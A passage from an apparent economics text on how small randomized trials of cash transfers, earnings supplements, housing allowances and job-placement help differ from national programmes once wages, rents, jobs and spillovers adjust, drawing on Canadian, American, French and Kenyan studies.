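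Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents in the trial who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Vivalt and colleagues summarize the same study as showing no substantial improvement in the children's education. The trial tests how parents respond to extra money over three years, but the harm in the model comes largely from how they respond to a lower reward for skill over a whole childhood. No trial has varied that reward. Even if the trial's results matched the model's predictions perfectly, the largest part of the predicted loss would remain untested, much like rule B's market gains in the example at the start.

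The model's forecast has therefore not been checked directly, though the trials do not contradict it. The forecast is about taxes, wages and the next generation, while the trials measured what people did with money they were given.

### Two readings of the same results

Supporters believe the trials refute critics of basic income. Landry's Jain Family Institute report, *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024), concludes that the American pilots "refute many of the negative predictions made by critics" and are consistent with no appreciable reduction in work. WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from German evidence.

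This reading is right as a response to the prediction that people would stop working in large numbers. At the pessimistic end of the American interval, 7.4 in every 100 people would leave work. Many economists had never expected a larger effect. When Vivalt and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results, those affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research were fairly accurate about the effect on work.

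The claim of "no reduction" is harder to defend. OpenResearch's published estimate has doubled since Landry wrote. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 were randomized trials with published results on employment. The average effect across those 30 was an increase of 0.8 percentage points, but only four of them had at least 500 recipients. By the sample-size rule, detecting a fall like OpenResearch's takes about 1,700 people in each group, so most of these trials were far too small to detect one on their own. A simple average also gives a trial with 50 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000.

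Weaker study designs can make the payments look even better. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for cash payments, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it reviewed. The memo mixes randomized trials with other studies and participants' own accounts. During OpenResearch's trial, incomes rose in both the treatment and control groups, but the payments slowed the rise. Without a control group, the payments would have appeared to cause the increase.

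The other reading is that these results provide little evidence about a universal scheme funded by taxes. Vivalt and colleagues leave the general-equilibrium effects of such a scheme to future work. The economist Gustavo Ventura, quoted by Blei in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, says that other economy-wide models also find a basic income to be "generically a bad idea". Those models all rely on responses that nobody has observed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

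The trials are more directly informative about a targeted programme that a government could fund from its existing budget, because such a programme resembles the trials. For a policy of paying everyone $1,000 a month, they measure the response to extra income, which a simulator needs, but modellers still have to assume how people would respond to the taxes that fund it.

### Pilots for workers displaced by AI

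In 2026, some organizers began presenting basic income as a response to job losses from artificial intelligence. One such pilot, the AI Dividend, started in late March, according to ZDNet Korea. Thubron reports in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* that two non-profit organizations planned to pay 25 to 50 affected workers for a year and had raised $300,000, enough for 25. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) covers pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly funded by Google, that paid about $1,300 a month for a year.

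Governments seem to have been slower to use this argument for their own pilots. Ireland pays a weekly income to 2,000 artists drawn at random from more than 8,000 applicants (Dunbar, *Get £1600 a month to do 'nothing'*), but it did not select them for having lost work to AI. Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed national payments, also called an AI Dividend, that would begin automatically when the economy met certain conditions. A tax on the use of AI and public stakes in AI companies would fund them.

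A pilot with 25 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, eight times the employment effect that OpenResearch found. A larger pilot would still test the payments in today's labour market, where a displaced programmer can look for other work. If AI removed many jobs at once, recipients would have fewer jobs to turn down, and taxable earnings might shrink while more people needed the payments. Daruich and Fernández examined a version of this case by raising the risk of job loss in their model, and found that the costs and benefits of a basic income change as that risk grows.

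## Canada's earnings supplement and American tax credits

An earnings supplement goes only to people with a job, unlike a basic income. In the 1990s the Canadian government tested a generous supplement, the Self-Sufficiency Project, in a trial that showed a net gain for society. Three economists then built a model of the labour market that closely predicted some of the trial's main results. When they simulated offering the supplement to everyone on welfare, they found a net loss for society.

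### A supplement for leaving welfare

The project was for single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year. They had one more year to find a job of at least 30 hours a week. Those who did so and left welfare could collect the supplement for up to three years, in every month that they worked full time. Michalopoulos, Tattrie and colleagues (2002), in *Making Work Pay*, give the yearly amount as

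(benchmark − earnings) / 2.

The benchmark was $37,000 in British Columbia and $30,000 in New Brunswick, the two provinces in the trial. A parent in British Columbia who worked 35 hours a week at $7 an hour earned $12,740 a year. Her supplement was (37,000 − 12,740)/2 = $12,130, which brought her income before tax to $24,870. With two children, she would have had $17,111 on welfare.

Since (37,000 − Y)/2 equals 18,500 − 0.5Y, this is a negative income tax with a guarantee of $18,500 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, except that parents who work fewer than 30 hours receive no supplement. The exception removes most of the incentive to cut hours. If the parent in the example went from 35 hours to 25 under an ordinary negative income tax on those terms, she would lose $3,640 in wages and get half of that back. Under the Canadian rule, she would lose the wages and the whole supplement, a total of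 $15,770, though she could return to welfare.

Between November 1992 and March 1995, random assignment put 2,880 parents in the group that received the offer and 2,849 in a control group. About 36% of the first group found full-time work in time, and they collected $18,256 each on average. The effect on full-time work peaked at 15 percentage points at the start of the second year, when about 30% of the parents with the offer worked full time and about 15% of the control group did. Michalopoulos and colleagues report these averages:

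| Time since assignment | Effect (points) | Control group | With the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +6.4 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| Second year | +12.6 | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| Third year | +9.3 | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Fourth year | +6.1 | 22.3% | 28.5% |
| Months 49 to 51 | +3.3 | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Months 52 to 54 | +1.5 | 26.5% | 28.0% |

The share of parents with the offer who worked full time hardly changed after the second year. The effect faded because the control group caught up, while new jobs among parents with the offer only made up for the jobs that supplement recipients lost. So the supplement mostly brought forward work that many parents would have found later without it. Losing the supplement also seems to have led some parents to stop working full time. Among 291 parents who collected it regularly until their three years ran out, the share in full-time work fell from over 90% six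 months before the end to about 70% eight months after, although a few would have left their jobs anyway.

The supplement still raised participants' incomes by more than it cost the government. About a year and a half in, it raised their after-tax income by $165 a month and cost the government $58 a month in extra payments, net of taxes. In the Seattle and Denver trial of a negative income tax, by contrast, taxpayers spent about $3 to raise couples' incomes by $1. Over five years, the average Canadian participant gained $5,256 and the government lost $2,691, including administrative costs, for a net gain to society of $2,565 per participant.

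### Staying on welfare to qualify

Parents in the main trial had already spent a year on welfare when they first heard of the supplement. Under a permanent policy, new claimants would know about it from the start, and some might stay on welfare longer to qualify. The main trial could not measure this anticipation effect, so researchers ran a second trial with 3,315 single parents in British Columbia who had just gone on welfare. They told half of the parents by letter that they would become eligible for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year.

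The letter changed few people's plans. Ford, Gyarmati and colleagues (2003), in *Can Work Incentives Pay for Themselves?*, found that it raised welfare receipt by 3.9 percentage points in the first year, and that full-time work did not fall. Of the group, 58% stayed on welfare long enough to qualify, and most of them would evidently have stayed without the letter.

The later benefits far outweighed this early drawback. The offer raised full-time employment by 11.7 percentage points in the third year, and by 4.9 points in the sixth, when nobody was still receiving the supplement. Over the six years the average participant gained $7,504, at a net cost to the government of $660.

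However, everyone in this second trial was already on welfare, so it could not show whether people with jobs or unemployment insurance would go on welfare to qualify. Claimants might also respond more to a well-known national programme, which they would hear about from friends and caseworkers, than to a letter from a research organization.

### A model of looking for work

In *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs*, Lise, Seitz and Smith (2005) set out to predict what would happen if the supplement became national policy. Their model follows people with little education month by month:

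1. **Status.** Everyone is employed, on unemployment insurance or on welfare. People whose insurance runs out go on welfare.
2. **Search.** People without a job choose how hard to look for one. The cost of searching rises faster than the effort, so that looking twice as hard costs about 3.6 times as much.
3. **Matching.** If p is a person's search effort, V the number of vacancies, F the total number of jobs (filled or vacant) and λ the average number of applications per job, the monthly chance of being hired is p × (V/F) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. The last factor is 0.63 when λ is 1 and 0.43 when λ is 2, so each person's chances fall when others search harder.
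4. **Wages.** The worker and the firm split the gain from the match evenly. How much the worker gets depends on what she could fall back on without the job, and the wage cannot go below the legal minimum.
5. **Jobs.** Firms create vacancies until a new one would bring no expected profit.
6. **Rules.** People qualify for the supplement after 12 months on welfare, have 12 months to find work and can then collect it for 36 months. The model leaves out the 30-hour requirement because nobody in it chooses their hours.

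The economists set the model's parameters with data on the control group and general statistics on wages, benefits and job tenure, using no data from the parents who had been offered the supplement. They then simulated giving the supplement to a small number of welfare recipients, holding wages and vacancies fixed, and compared the predictions with the trial's results. Todd and Wolpin ran the same kind of check on Mexico's school grants.

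The model's predictions were very close to the measured effects. After 12 months, the offer had lowered the share of parents who had not yet left welfare for work by 17.8 percentage points, and the model predicted 17.3. After 35 months, the reduction was 12.3 points, and the model predicted 11.8. Among new claimants, Ford and colleagues measured a delayed-exit effect of 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, and the model predicted 4.3.

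These results are for British Columbia. The model did not reproduce the trial's results in New Brunswick, which is partly why Lise and colleagues chose British Columbia for their national simulation. The close fit in British Columbia is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because a model that correctly describes how people look for work should fit the results in both provinces.

The comparison also stops when people leave welfare for work, so it does not test how long their jobs last. In *Evaluating search and matching models using experimental data*, Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) found that the model's treatment of search effort agreed with the trial but its constant rate of job loss did not. In the national simulation, 1.37% of jobs end each month, so about 15% of new workers lose their job within a year. In the trial, about 30% of the parents who took up the supplement had lost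 their full-time work by the start of the second year, and most of them had started only months before.

The amounts of money differ even more. In the simulation, with wages and vacancies held fixed, 53 people per 1,000 become eligible over five years and collect $1,198,843 in supplements, or about $22,600 per eligible person. In the trial, 36% of those eligible collected an average of $18,256, or about $6,600 per eligible person. The simulated gain in output is about $45,000 per eligible person, while the trial's participants gained $4,100 each in earnings and fringe benefits. The figures are not fully comparable, since output includes employers' profits and the simulation covers childless adults as well as parents, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. The simulation's jobs last too long and it omits the 30-hour rule, which probably explains part of the gap.

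### From a gain to a loss

Lise and colleagues then offered the supplement to every simulated welfare recipient and let wages, vacancies and everyone's search effort adjust. These are some of the results, with pay as a monthly average over the first six months in a job:

| | No supplement | Supplement for all |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 90.15% | 89.72% |
| On unemployment insurance | 5.80% | 5.92% |
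| On welfare | 4.05% | 4.36% |
| Expected time on welfare | 31.0 months | 30.0 months |
| Expected time on unemployment insurance | 5.07 months | 5.16 months |
| Starting pay, hired from welfare with the supplement | $938 (before it existed) | $894 |
| Starting pay, hired in last month of insurance | $972 | $1,097 |

Three feedbacks produce these changes. The first is displacement. Welfare recipients who can earn the supplement search harder for work and take some of the vacancies that people on unemployment insurance would have filled. More of these insured workers then run out of benefits and go on welfare, so the number of people on welfare rises even though recipients leave sooner.

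Recipients also accept lower wages, because the supplement makes even a badly paid job attractive. Their starting pay falls by only 5%, to $894 a month, which is what someone earns working 37.5 hours a week at the minimum wage of $5.50 an hour. Without a minimum wage, employers would take more of the supplement's value.

Delayed exit is the third feedback. People stay on welfare longer during the first 15 months to qualify, and people on unemployment insurance search less hard because running out of benefits is less bad than before. This better fallback also gives them more bargaining power, so those in their last month of insurance start on 13% more pay. Firms keep less of the gain from each match, and some jobs disappear.

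The effect on the cost-benefit calculation is large. The table gives dollars per 1,000 people in the low-skilled labour force over five years. It excludes the supplements themselves, because they transfer money from taxpayers to recipients, but it counts 50 cents of economic damage for each extra dollar of tax.

| | Wages and jobs fixed | Wages and jobs adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | +2,383,891 | −884,011 |
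| Cost of running the programme | −128,276 | −154,047 |
| Damage from extra taxes | −493,144 | −944,386 |
| Net gain | +1,762,470 | −1,982,444 |

Output accounts for 87% of the swing. In the first column, every job a recipient takes is a new job, while in the second, the total number of jobs falls. Without the assumption about taxes, the result still changes from a gain of $2.30 million to a loss of $0.99 million.

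### How much the trial supports the reversal

The trial confirmed that the model predicts how quickly people leave welfare when they can earn a supplement, and how many delay leaving to qualify. It provided no evidence on the model's predictions about other job seekers, their wages or the number of jobs. Lise and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody could test those predictions because no government had introduced the supplement on a wide scale.

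One of their checks suggests that the trial has very little bearing on the reversal. They reran everything with two other values for how steeply the cost of searching rises with effort. The predicted effect on welfare exits after 12 months was 14.0 points with the first value and 20.1 with the second. The original value gave 17.3, which is clearly closer to the trial's 17.8. But the predicted national loss was $1.86 million with the first value, $1.91 million with the second and $1.98 million with the original. A government that had never run the trial, and had picked a badly fitting value, would have forecast almost the same loss.

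The loss comes mainly from how wages and jobs respond, and part of that response is hard to believe. Someone about to run out of unemployment insurance would have to be able to negotiate a 13% higher wage because her alternative is a year on welfare followed by a chance at the supplement. That might be realistic for a skilled worker, but shops and restaurants usually offer a fixed wage.

The predicted fall in employment, 0.43 percentage points, would be almost impossible to test directly. If employment rates in similar local labour markets typically differ by 2 points (the invented figure used for Dauphin), a trial would need about 340 markets with the supplement and 340 without to detect the fall reliably. The 13% rise in starting pay would be much easier to detect. If a trial in a few dozen markets found no such rise, that would remove the main reason for expecting fewer jobs.

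A simpler calculation with the trial's own figures shows that displacement could still matter a great deal. Participants earned $4,100 more each, and the programme cost $1,536 per person to run. If other workers lost 63% of participants' gains, society's gain would be zero. If each dollar of the government's net cost also caused 50 cents of damage, a 30% loss would erase the gain, and an even smaller loss would do so if displaced workers claimed benefits. In an earlier simulation of an American bonus for finding work quickly, cited by Lise and colleagues, displacement cancelled 30% to 60% of the gain in employment. A French trial has since measured displacement among real job seekers. A net loss is therefore plausible even without relying on this particular model, though the size of the loss is not well established.

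The sign of the result also depended on the province. In an earlier version of the paper, Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003) reported that market effects turned the gain into a loss in British Columbia and reduced it to about a tenth of its size in New Brunswick.

Both columns of the cost-benefit table are for a supplement offered to everyone on welfare, but the trial enrolled only single parents. The economists modelled the wider group partly to keep the model manageable and partly because they expected a real programme to cover everyone. A programme for single parents alone would cover a smaller share of the labour market, so it should displace fewer workers.

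### Choosing among versions of the supplement

Lise and colleagues also simulated three cheaper versions, and the results show how market effects can change the ranking of policies. The figures are net gains in millions of dollars per 1,000 people:

| Version | Wages and jobs fixed | Wages and jobs adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Original supplement | +1.76 | −1.98 |
| Supplement cut by 75% | +2.07 | −0.92 |
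| Payments for 12 months instead of 36 | +1.51 | −1.47 |
| 24 months on welfare to qualify instead of 12 | +1.15 | −0.97 |

With wages and jobs fixed, the 24-month wait is the worst of the four versions. When wages and jobs adjust, it is nearly the best, because fewer people will stay on welfare for two years to qualify. An optimizer would pick the smallest supplement in either case, but in the second column every version scores below zero, the score for having no supplement. The trial tested only the version in the first row, and only its direct effects. Nobody has offered parents a quarter of the supplement to see whether they would still take jobs, although that trial would be easy to run.

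In New Brunswick, the project tested adding job coaching, help with résumés and news of job openings to the supplement for some parents. About half of these parents took up the supplement, compared with about a third of those offered only the supplement, and the effects near the end of the study were stronger. None of the simulated versions includes such services, so the search could not have found this combination.

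### A larger tax credit for single adults

The main American earnings supplement is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which low earners claim on their tax returns. It is worth thousands of dollars a year to many parents, but in the mid-2010s a worker without dependent children could get at most about $500. The research organization MDRC, which had helped evaluate the Canadian project, tested a larger credit for this group in a trial called Paycheck Plus. About 6,000 single adults joined in New York and about 4,000 in Atlanta. MDRC randomly chose half of them in each city to be offered up to $2,000 a year for three years.

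Most people who earned enough to qualify claimed the money, though they had to apply for it separately from the ordinary credit. Payments in New York averaged about $1,400. A national credit that arrived with the tax refund might reach more of those who qualify, so the separate application is probably one reason the trial underestimated the effects of such a credit.

In New York the offer raised employment by about 2 percentage points, with a larger increase among women than men. In Atlanta it produced no clear increase overall. The effects in the two cities may differ less than these results suggest. If three-quarters of the control group works, a trial with 2,000 people in each arm has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the Atlanta trial had about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points. The separate estimates for men and women are even less certain, because each uses about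 half the sample.

The Canadian supplement's effect at its peak was several times larger than that of Paycheck Plus, but the supplement was also far more generous. A parent earning $12,740 a year could nearly double her income with it, while a single adult with the same earnings would have gained at most 16% from Paycheck Plus.

### Who gets the money when everyone qualifies

A few thousand people with a larger credit cannot change wages in New York. With a national credit, more people would want low-paid jobs, and employers could fill them for less. Suppose that the credit adds 10% to pay. Let ε be the percentage by which people offer more work when their pay rises by 1%, and η the percentage by which employers hire more when wages fall by 1%. In a simple competitive market where every worker gets the credit, wages fall by about

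10% × ε/(ε + η).

With invented values of 0.5 for ε and 1 for η, wages fall by 3.3%, so employers capture a third of the credit. Workers end up 6.7% better off instead of 10%, and they work 3.3% more instead of the 5% that a small trial would find.

The economist Jesse Rothstein simulated this for the existing credit in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010). With his preferred values, each dollar spent on the credit raised workers' after-tax incomes by $0.73. A dollar spent on a negative income tax raised them by $1.39, because people worked less and employers had to pay more. Small trials of a negative income tax would not detect that gain, and Paycheck Plus would not detect the loss under the credit.

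Rothstein's figures also come from a simulation, and they depend on values for ε and η that are hard to measure. In his simulation, workers who do not qualify for the credit lose because they compete for the same jobs at lower wages, but in the Canadian simulation by Lise and colleagues, most other workers' starting pay rises. A small trial like Paycheck Plus could not show which model is right, because both are compatible with what such a trial can measure.

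### Working hours that one person cannot change

The second difference between a small trial and a national credit works in the opposite direction, because many employers set hours for their whole staff. If one cashier in a shop joins a trial that rewards longer hours, the manager has no reason to change the rota, and the cashier must find another job or keep the same hours. If a national credit leads half of the staff to want longer shifts, the manager may well offer them.

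The Canadian trial provides some evidence of this constraint. Ford and colleagues report that most of the parents who qualified for the supplement but never collected it were interested in it but could not find enough work. Under a national programme, employers might lengthen some 25-hour jobs to 30 hours so that their staff could collect the supplement.

*Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) looked for such effects in Danish tax records. Above the income where Denmark's top tax rate began, people kept about 30% less of each extra krone they earned. If everyone could choose their hours, many people would have stopped just below that income. Some did, but the response among married women implied an elasticity of only about 0.02. At another threshold, where the drop was about 10%, there was almost no response.

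Thresholds shared by more workers produced larger responses, and firms offered jobs to suit the threshold most of their workers faced, a sign that employers were involved. Chetty and colleagues conclude that a tax change for everyone may have a much larger long-run effect than comparisons between individuals suggest. Their evidence concerns the earnings of people who already had jobs, many of them well paid, so it is only a rough guide to whether a credit would bring low-paid Americans into work.

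A government therefore cannot correct a result like New York's by a fixed percentage. Suppose a trial finds that a credit raises employment by 2 points. If employers capture a third of the credit nationally, the effect falls to about 1.3 points. If flexible hours instead double people's response, it rises to 4 points. With both changes, it would be about 2.7 points. A trial could tell these cases apart only if it included enough of a local labour market for employers to change the pay and hours they offer.

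## Trials that covered whole markets or tested delivery at scale

In the early 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was considering a national housing allowance for poor families. Medical prices had risen quickly after Medicare began, and officials worried that landlords would likewise raise rents and absorb the allowance. A trial with a few hundred scattered families could not settle this, so HUD had the research organization RAND offer the allowance to every eligible household in two counties. Later trials in France and Kenya varied the share of people treated across many local markets, and another in Kenya compared the same scheme when run by the government and by a charity.

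### Housing allowances in two counties

Barnett and Lowry (1979), in *How Housing Allowances Affect Housing Prices*, explain that RAND chose the counties because their housing markets differed. Brown County, Wisconsin, around Green Bay, had a tight market, with 5.1% of rental homes empty. St. Joseph County, Indiana, around South Bend, had lost factory jobs and residents, and 10.6% of its rental homes were empty.

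If C is the local cost of adequate housing for a family and Y is its adjusted income, the yearly allowance was

C − Y/4.

This is a negative income tax with a guarantee of C and a withdrawal rate of 25%, except that the family's home had to pass an inspection. Families did not have to spend any particular amount on housing, so they kept whatever they saved by finding a cheaper home. Because the programme was to last ten years, they had less reason than families in the three-year trials to treat the money as a windfall.

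Most experts expected rents to rise, and in 1972 the economist Henry Aaron put the increase at about 10%. After the trial began, two institutions each simulated a local housing market with and without allowances and compared the results.

The National Bureau of Economic Research modelled Pittsburgh and Chicago, using 90 types of dwelling. In its simulations, average rents fell by about 3% in both cities, but after six years rents were more than 10% higher for a fifth of all dwellings and more than 10% lower for almost a quarter. The Urban Institute modelled the two trial sites and predicted that participants would pay up to 27% more for housing of the same quality, while eligible families who did not take part would pay up to 36% less.

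Lowry (1982), in *Experimenting with Housing Allowances*, gives the final measurements, which cover the programme's first three years:

| | Green Bay area | South Bend area |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Institute forecast, average housing price | 0% | +5% |
| Measured one-time rise in participants' rents | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Measured effect on other rents | None detected | None detected |
| Yearly growth in all rents | 5.6% | 4.4% |

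Rents grew by 5.8% a year nationally and 5.2% in the surrounding region, so neither county's rent growth was unusual. The Urban Institute's average forecast for Green Bay was about right, but the large shifts it predicted between participants and other poor families did not appear. Its forecasts were also not entirely independent of the trial, because the preferred version used market data from the trial's surveys, and Barnett and Lowry suspect that early results may have influenced its parameters.

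### Why rents barely moved

By September 1978, 16% of renters in Brown County were receiving payments. The allowance raised their incomes by 22% on average, but they spent only about a fifth of the money on housing. Many already lived in adequate homes and had been spending half their income on them, so they used the rest for other things. Lowry estimates that participating renters consumed about 8% more housing than they otherwise would have. That adds about 1.3% (0.16 × 8%) to the county's demand for rental housing.

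The supply of acceptable homes also grew easily. About half of the enrolled families lived in homes that failed inspection, mostly because of minor hazards. The average repair cost about $100, including the value of unpaid work.

Vacant homes absorbed much of the remaining pressure. A landlord with an empty flat gains more by filling it than by raising the rent and risking another vacancy. Before the programme, similar homes rented for almost the same amount in both counties, about $1,730 to $1,760 a year, although vacancy rates differed widely. The RAND economist Peter Rydell used such comparisons to estimate that when 6% of homes are vacant, a 1% rise in demand raises rents by only 0.25%. On that estimate, the allowances raised rents in Brown County by about 0.3%, too little for any survey to detect.

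An ordinary small trial could have corrected much of the error in the forecasts. An earlier demonstration in Kansas City had suggested that each 1% of extra income from an allowance with housing standards would raise spending on housing by about 2%. A 22% rise in income would then raise participants' housing demand by 49% (1.22² = 1.49), and the Urban Institute predicted increases in their spending of up to 84%. With the Kansas City figure, total demand in Brown County would have risen by about 8% and rents by 2%, six times the estimate above. A trial with scattered families can measure how much they spend on housing, which is a direct response to the allowance, but simulating how landlords respond requires evidence from whole markets.

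Data from two counties, without a randomly chosen control group, can't rule out small effects on rents. Suppose that rent growth in similar counties typically differs by 1 percentage point a year (an invented figure), independently from year to year. Over three years, the estimate for one county would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so only an effect of about 5 points or more would be reliably detectable. The data would then make Aaron's 10% unlikely but wouldn't exclude a rise of 2% or 3%.

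In central South Bend, 27% of renters enrolled, but Barnett and Lowry found that rents there rose no faster than rents for similar homes elsewhere in the county. They acknowledge that demand there had been falling, which could have hidden a small effect.

RAND later built its own model from the programme's data on demand. Under the model's most adverse assumptions, prices for housing that suited participants peaked at 3.5% above their starting level in Brown County and 2.5% in St. Joseph County, then fell as repairs added to the supply. RAND built the model with hindsight, but the results suggest that a short trial would overstate the lasting effect on rents.

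Lowry concludes that a national programme would probably not raise rents much, even in moderately tight markets. The trial's evidence is weaker for large cities with almost no vacant homes, because RAND considered only areas with fewer than 250,000 people.

### Randomizing the share treated in France

Dauphin and the two American counties had no randomly chosen comparison towns. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets, such as cities. They first randomly set the share of eligible job seekers in each market who would be assigned to the programme, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which individuals made up that share.

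In the notation used earlier, this two-stage design randomizes both a person's own treatment, d, and the share treated, s. It gives estimates of three quantities:

- The gap between treated and untreated people in the same market: E[Y(1, s, short) − Y(0, s, short)]
- The spillover on untreated people: E[Y(0, s, short) − Y(0, 0, short)]
- The effect of treating everyone eligible: E[Y(1, 1, short) − Y(0, 0, short)]

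An ordinary trial measures only the first. The second compares untreated people in markets where others received help with untreated people in markets where nobody did. Because the markets were assigned at random, a systematic difference between these two groups must come from the help that others received. If that help lowered untreated people's employment, the difference measures displacement.

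The average effect on all eligible people in a market, treated or not, is

s × (gap) + spillover.

For example, suppose (with invented figures) that 20% of job seekers find a stable job in markets without the programme. In markets where half receive help, 21.5% of those helped and 19% of the others find one. An ordinary trial would measure the 2.5-point gap between these two groups. The spillover, which is the difference between the 19% and the 20% in markets without the programme, is −1 point, so the average effect is 0.5 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.25 points. This equals 0.5 points per person helped, a fifth of the apparent effect.

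In the 2012 working-paper version of their study, Crépon and colleagues report that after eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible people who had received no help. Displacement was worst where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers and where the labour market was weak. They conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

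This is direct evidence for displacement, one of the mechanisms behind the simulated reversal in Canada, but it does not test the wage increases that accounted for much of the simulated loss. Job-placement help also differs from an earnings supplement, which can make low-paid jobs more attractive and encourage employers to create more of them.

Even with 235 markets, displacement is hard to measure. If the markets were divided equally, 47 would be assigned to each share, so 141 partly treated markets could be compared with 47 untreated ones. If employment rates in similar markets typically differ by 2 points, as in the Dauphin example, the estimated spillover has a standard error of 2 × √(1/141 + 1/47), or 0.34 points, before adding the noise from surveying a limited number of people. The smallest spillover the trial could reliably detect would then be about 0.9 points, slightly less than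 the one in the invented example. The calculation above also leaves out losses among older or less educated workers, who were not eligible.

### Cash transfers across Kenyan villages

People who receive cash can spend it at their neighbours' shops, so their neighbours may gain too. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, measured this effect in a rural area of western Kenya with 653 villages and about 280,000 people. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments over eight months. In the programme's peak year, the transfers equalled about 16% of the treated areas' output.

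The researchers randomized places rather than individuals, in two stages. They divided the area into 68 groups of neighbouring villages. Two-thirds of the villages received transfers in 33 randomly chosen groups, and one-third did in the other 35. Every household with a thatched roof in a treated village received the money. About a third of households qualified, so roughly 22% of all households were paid in the 33 groups and 11% in the other 35.

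The median household answered the final survey about a year and a half after the payments began. These are the effects per household in dollars a year, adjusted for Kenya's lower prices (on that basis each transfer was worth $1,871). The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors:

| | Recipients | 95% interval | Non-recipients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | +339 | +124 to +553 | +335 | +93 to +576 |
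| Income, excluding transfers | +136 | −45 to +316 | +225 | +56 to +393 |
| Wage earnings | +74 | −46 to +193 | +183 | +54 to +311 |

Households that received no transfer were spending 13% more than they would have otherwise, and most of their extra income came from wages. Subtracting their gain in spending from the recipients' gain would have given an effect of $4, suggesting that the transfers had achieved almost nothing. Spillovers would thus have hidden most of the benefit here, whereas in France they made the programme look better than it was.

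The extra demand barely raised the price of goods. Egger and colleagues recorded monthly prices for 70 products in 61 markets and found that they rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when transfers were at their highest. Wages may have risen more. The hourly pay of employees in non-recipient households rose by an estimated $0.19, from an average of $0.70, but the interval runs from about zero to $0.39.

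The researchers measured the effect on the whole local economy by adding up the extra spending and investment over 29 months. Each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.60, and a separate calculation from incomes gave $2.50. Figures of this size are plausible because people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on locally produced goods and services. That became income for others, who spent 76% of it, and so on. If this continued forever, one dollar would generate 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or $3.17.

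An earlier structural simulation of cash transfers in rural Kenya had predicted a multiplier of 1.6 to 1.9. It correctly predicted that the local economy would gain more than the amount transferred, but it may have underestimated the gain. The evidence for an underestimate is not strong, because the researchers had little data on the first months after the payments, when people probably spent the most.

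Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses could meet the extra demand because they had idle capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller who spends much of the day waiting can grind more maize without hiring anyone. South Bend's landlords also had idle capacity, in the form of empty flats. If this explanation is right, the same transfers would raise prices more in an economy where shops and workers are already busy.

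### Where one market ends

In Kenya, the average household lived within 2 kilometres of seven other villages, and people bought and sold across village boundaries. Even a village that received no transfers could therefore gain from them. The simplest comparison, between poor households in treated and untreated villages, gave an estimated effect of $294 on recipients' spending. The estimate rose to $339 after Egger and colleagues accounted for money spent nearby. Mexico's school-grant trial also compared whole villages, but most of those villages were isolated.

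To allow for these links, the researchers calculated how much money had reached each 2-kilometre-wide ring around a household, and used a statistical criterion to decide how many rings to include. The criterion almost always selected only the nearest ring. The estimates therefore compare places near many transfers with places near few, and would not include an effect that reached every household in the area equally.

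Egger and colleagues argue that any remaining bias probably understates the gains, because the spillovers they found have the same sign as the direct effects. The same bias would also understate inflation, but they consider a large area-wide rise in prices unlikely because the increases they detected were so localized.

Larger units contain more of these links, but a trial has fewer of those units to compare. If France had been divided into 20 regions instead of 235 labour markets, fewer job seekers would have competed across a boundary. However, comparing ten treated regions with ten untreated ones could reliably detect only effects of at least 2.5 points, assuming that regions also typically differ by 2 points.

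### Small random changes in price

Online platforms face the same difficulty when they test what to pay their workers. If a ride-hailing company pays half of its drivers more, those drivers work longer and take trips from the others, so comparing the two halves exaggerates the effect of paying everyone more. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2021) proposed a method that needs only one market.

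Suppose the company pays $10 a trip. It adds 5 cents for a random half of its drivers and subtracts 5 cents for the rest. The two changes roughly cancel, so the total number of drivers at work and the number of trips each can expect hardly change. The difference between the halves therefore gives e, the percentage by which the number of drivers at work rises when their pay per trip rises by 1% and market conditions stay the same.

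A market model then converts e into the effect of paying everyone more. In a simplified version, drivers respond to their pay per trip multiplied by the number of trips they expect. Let κ be the percentage by which trips per driver fall when the number of drivers rises by 1%. If a 1% pay rise for everyone increases the number of drivers by x%, then

x = e × (1 − κx), so x = e/(1 + eκ).

With e = 1 and κ = 1, the number of drivers rises by 0.5%, half of what the comparison between drivers would suggest.

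The method assumes that the market is large and has settled, and that drivers affect each other only through the market-wide ratio of drivers to customers. If drivers mainly competed with others in the same neighbourhood, the formula would be wrong. The company must also know κ or be able to work it out from how it allocates trips. A 5-cent change reveals only the response close to $10, so it provides little evidence about a payment of $20.

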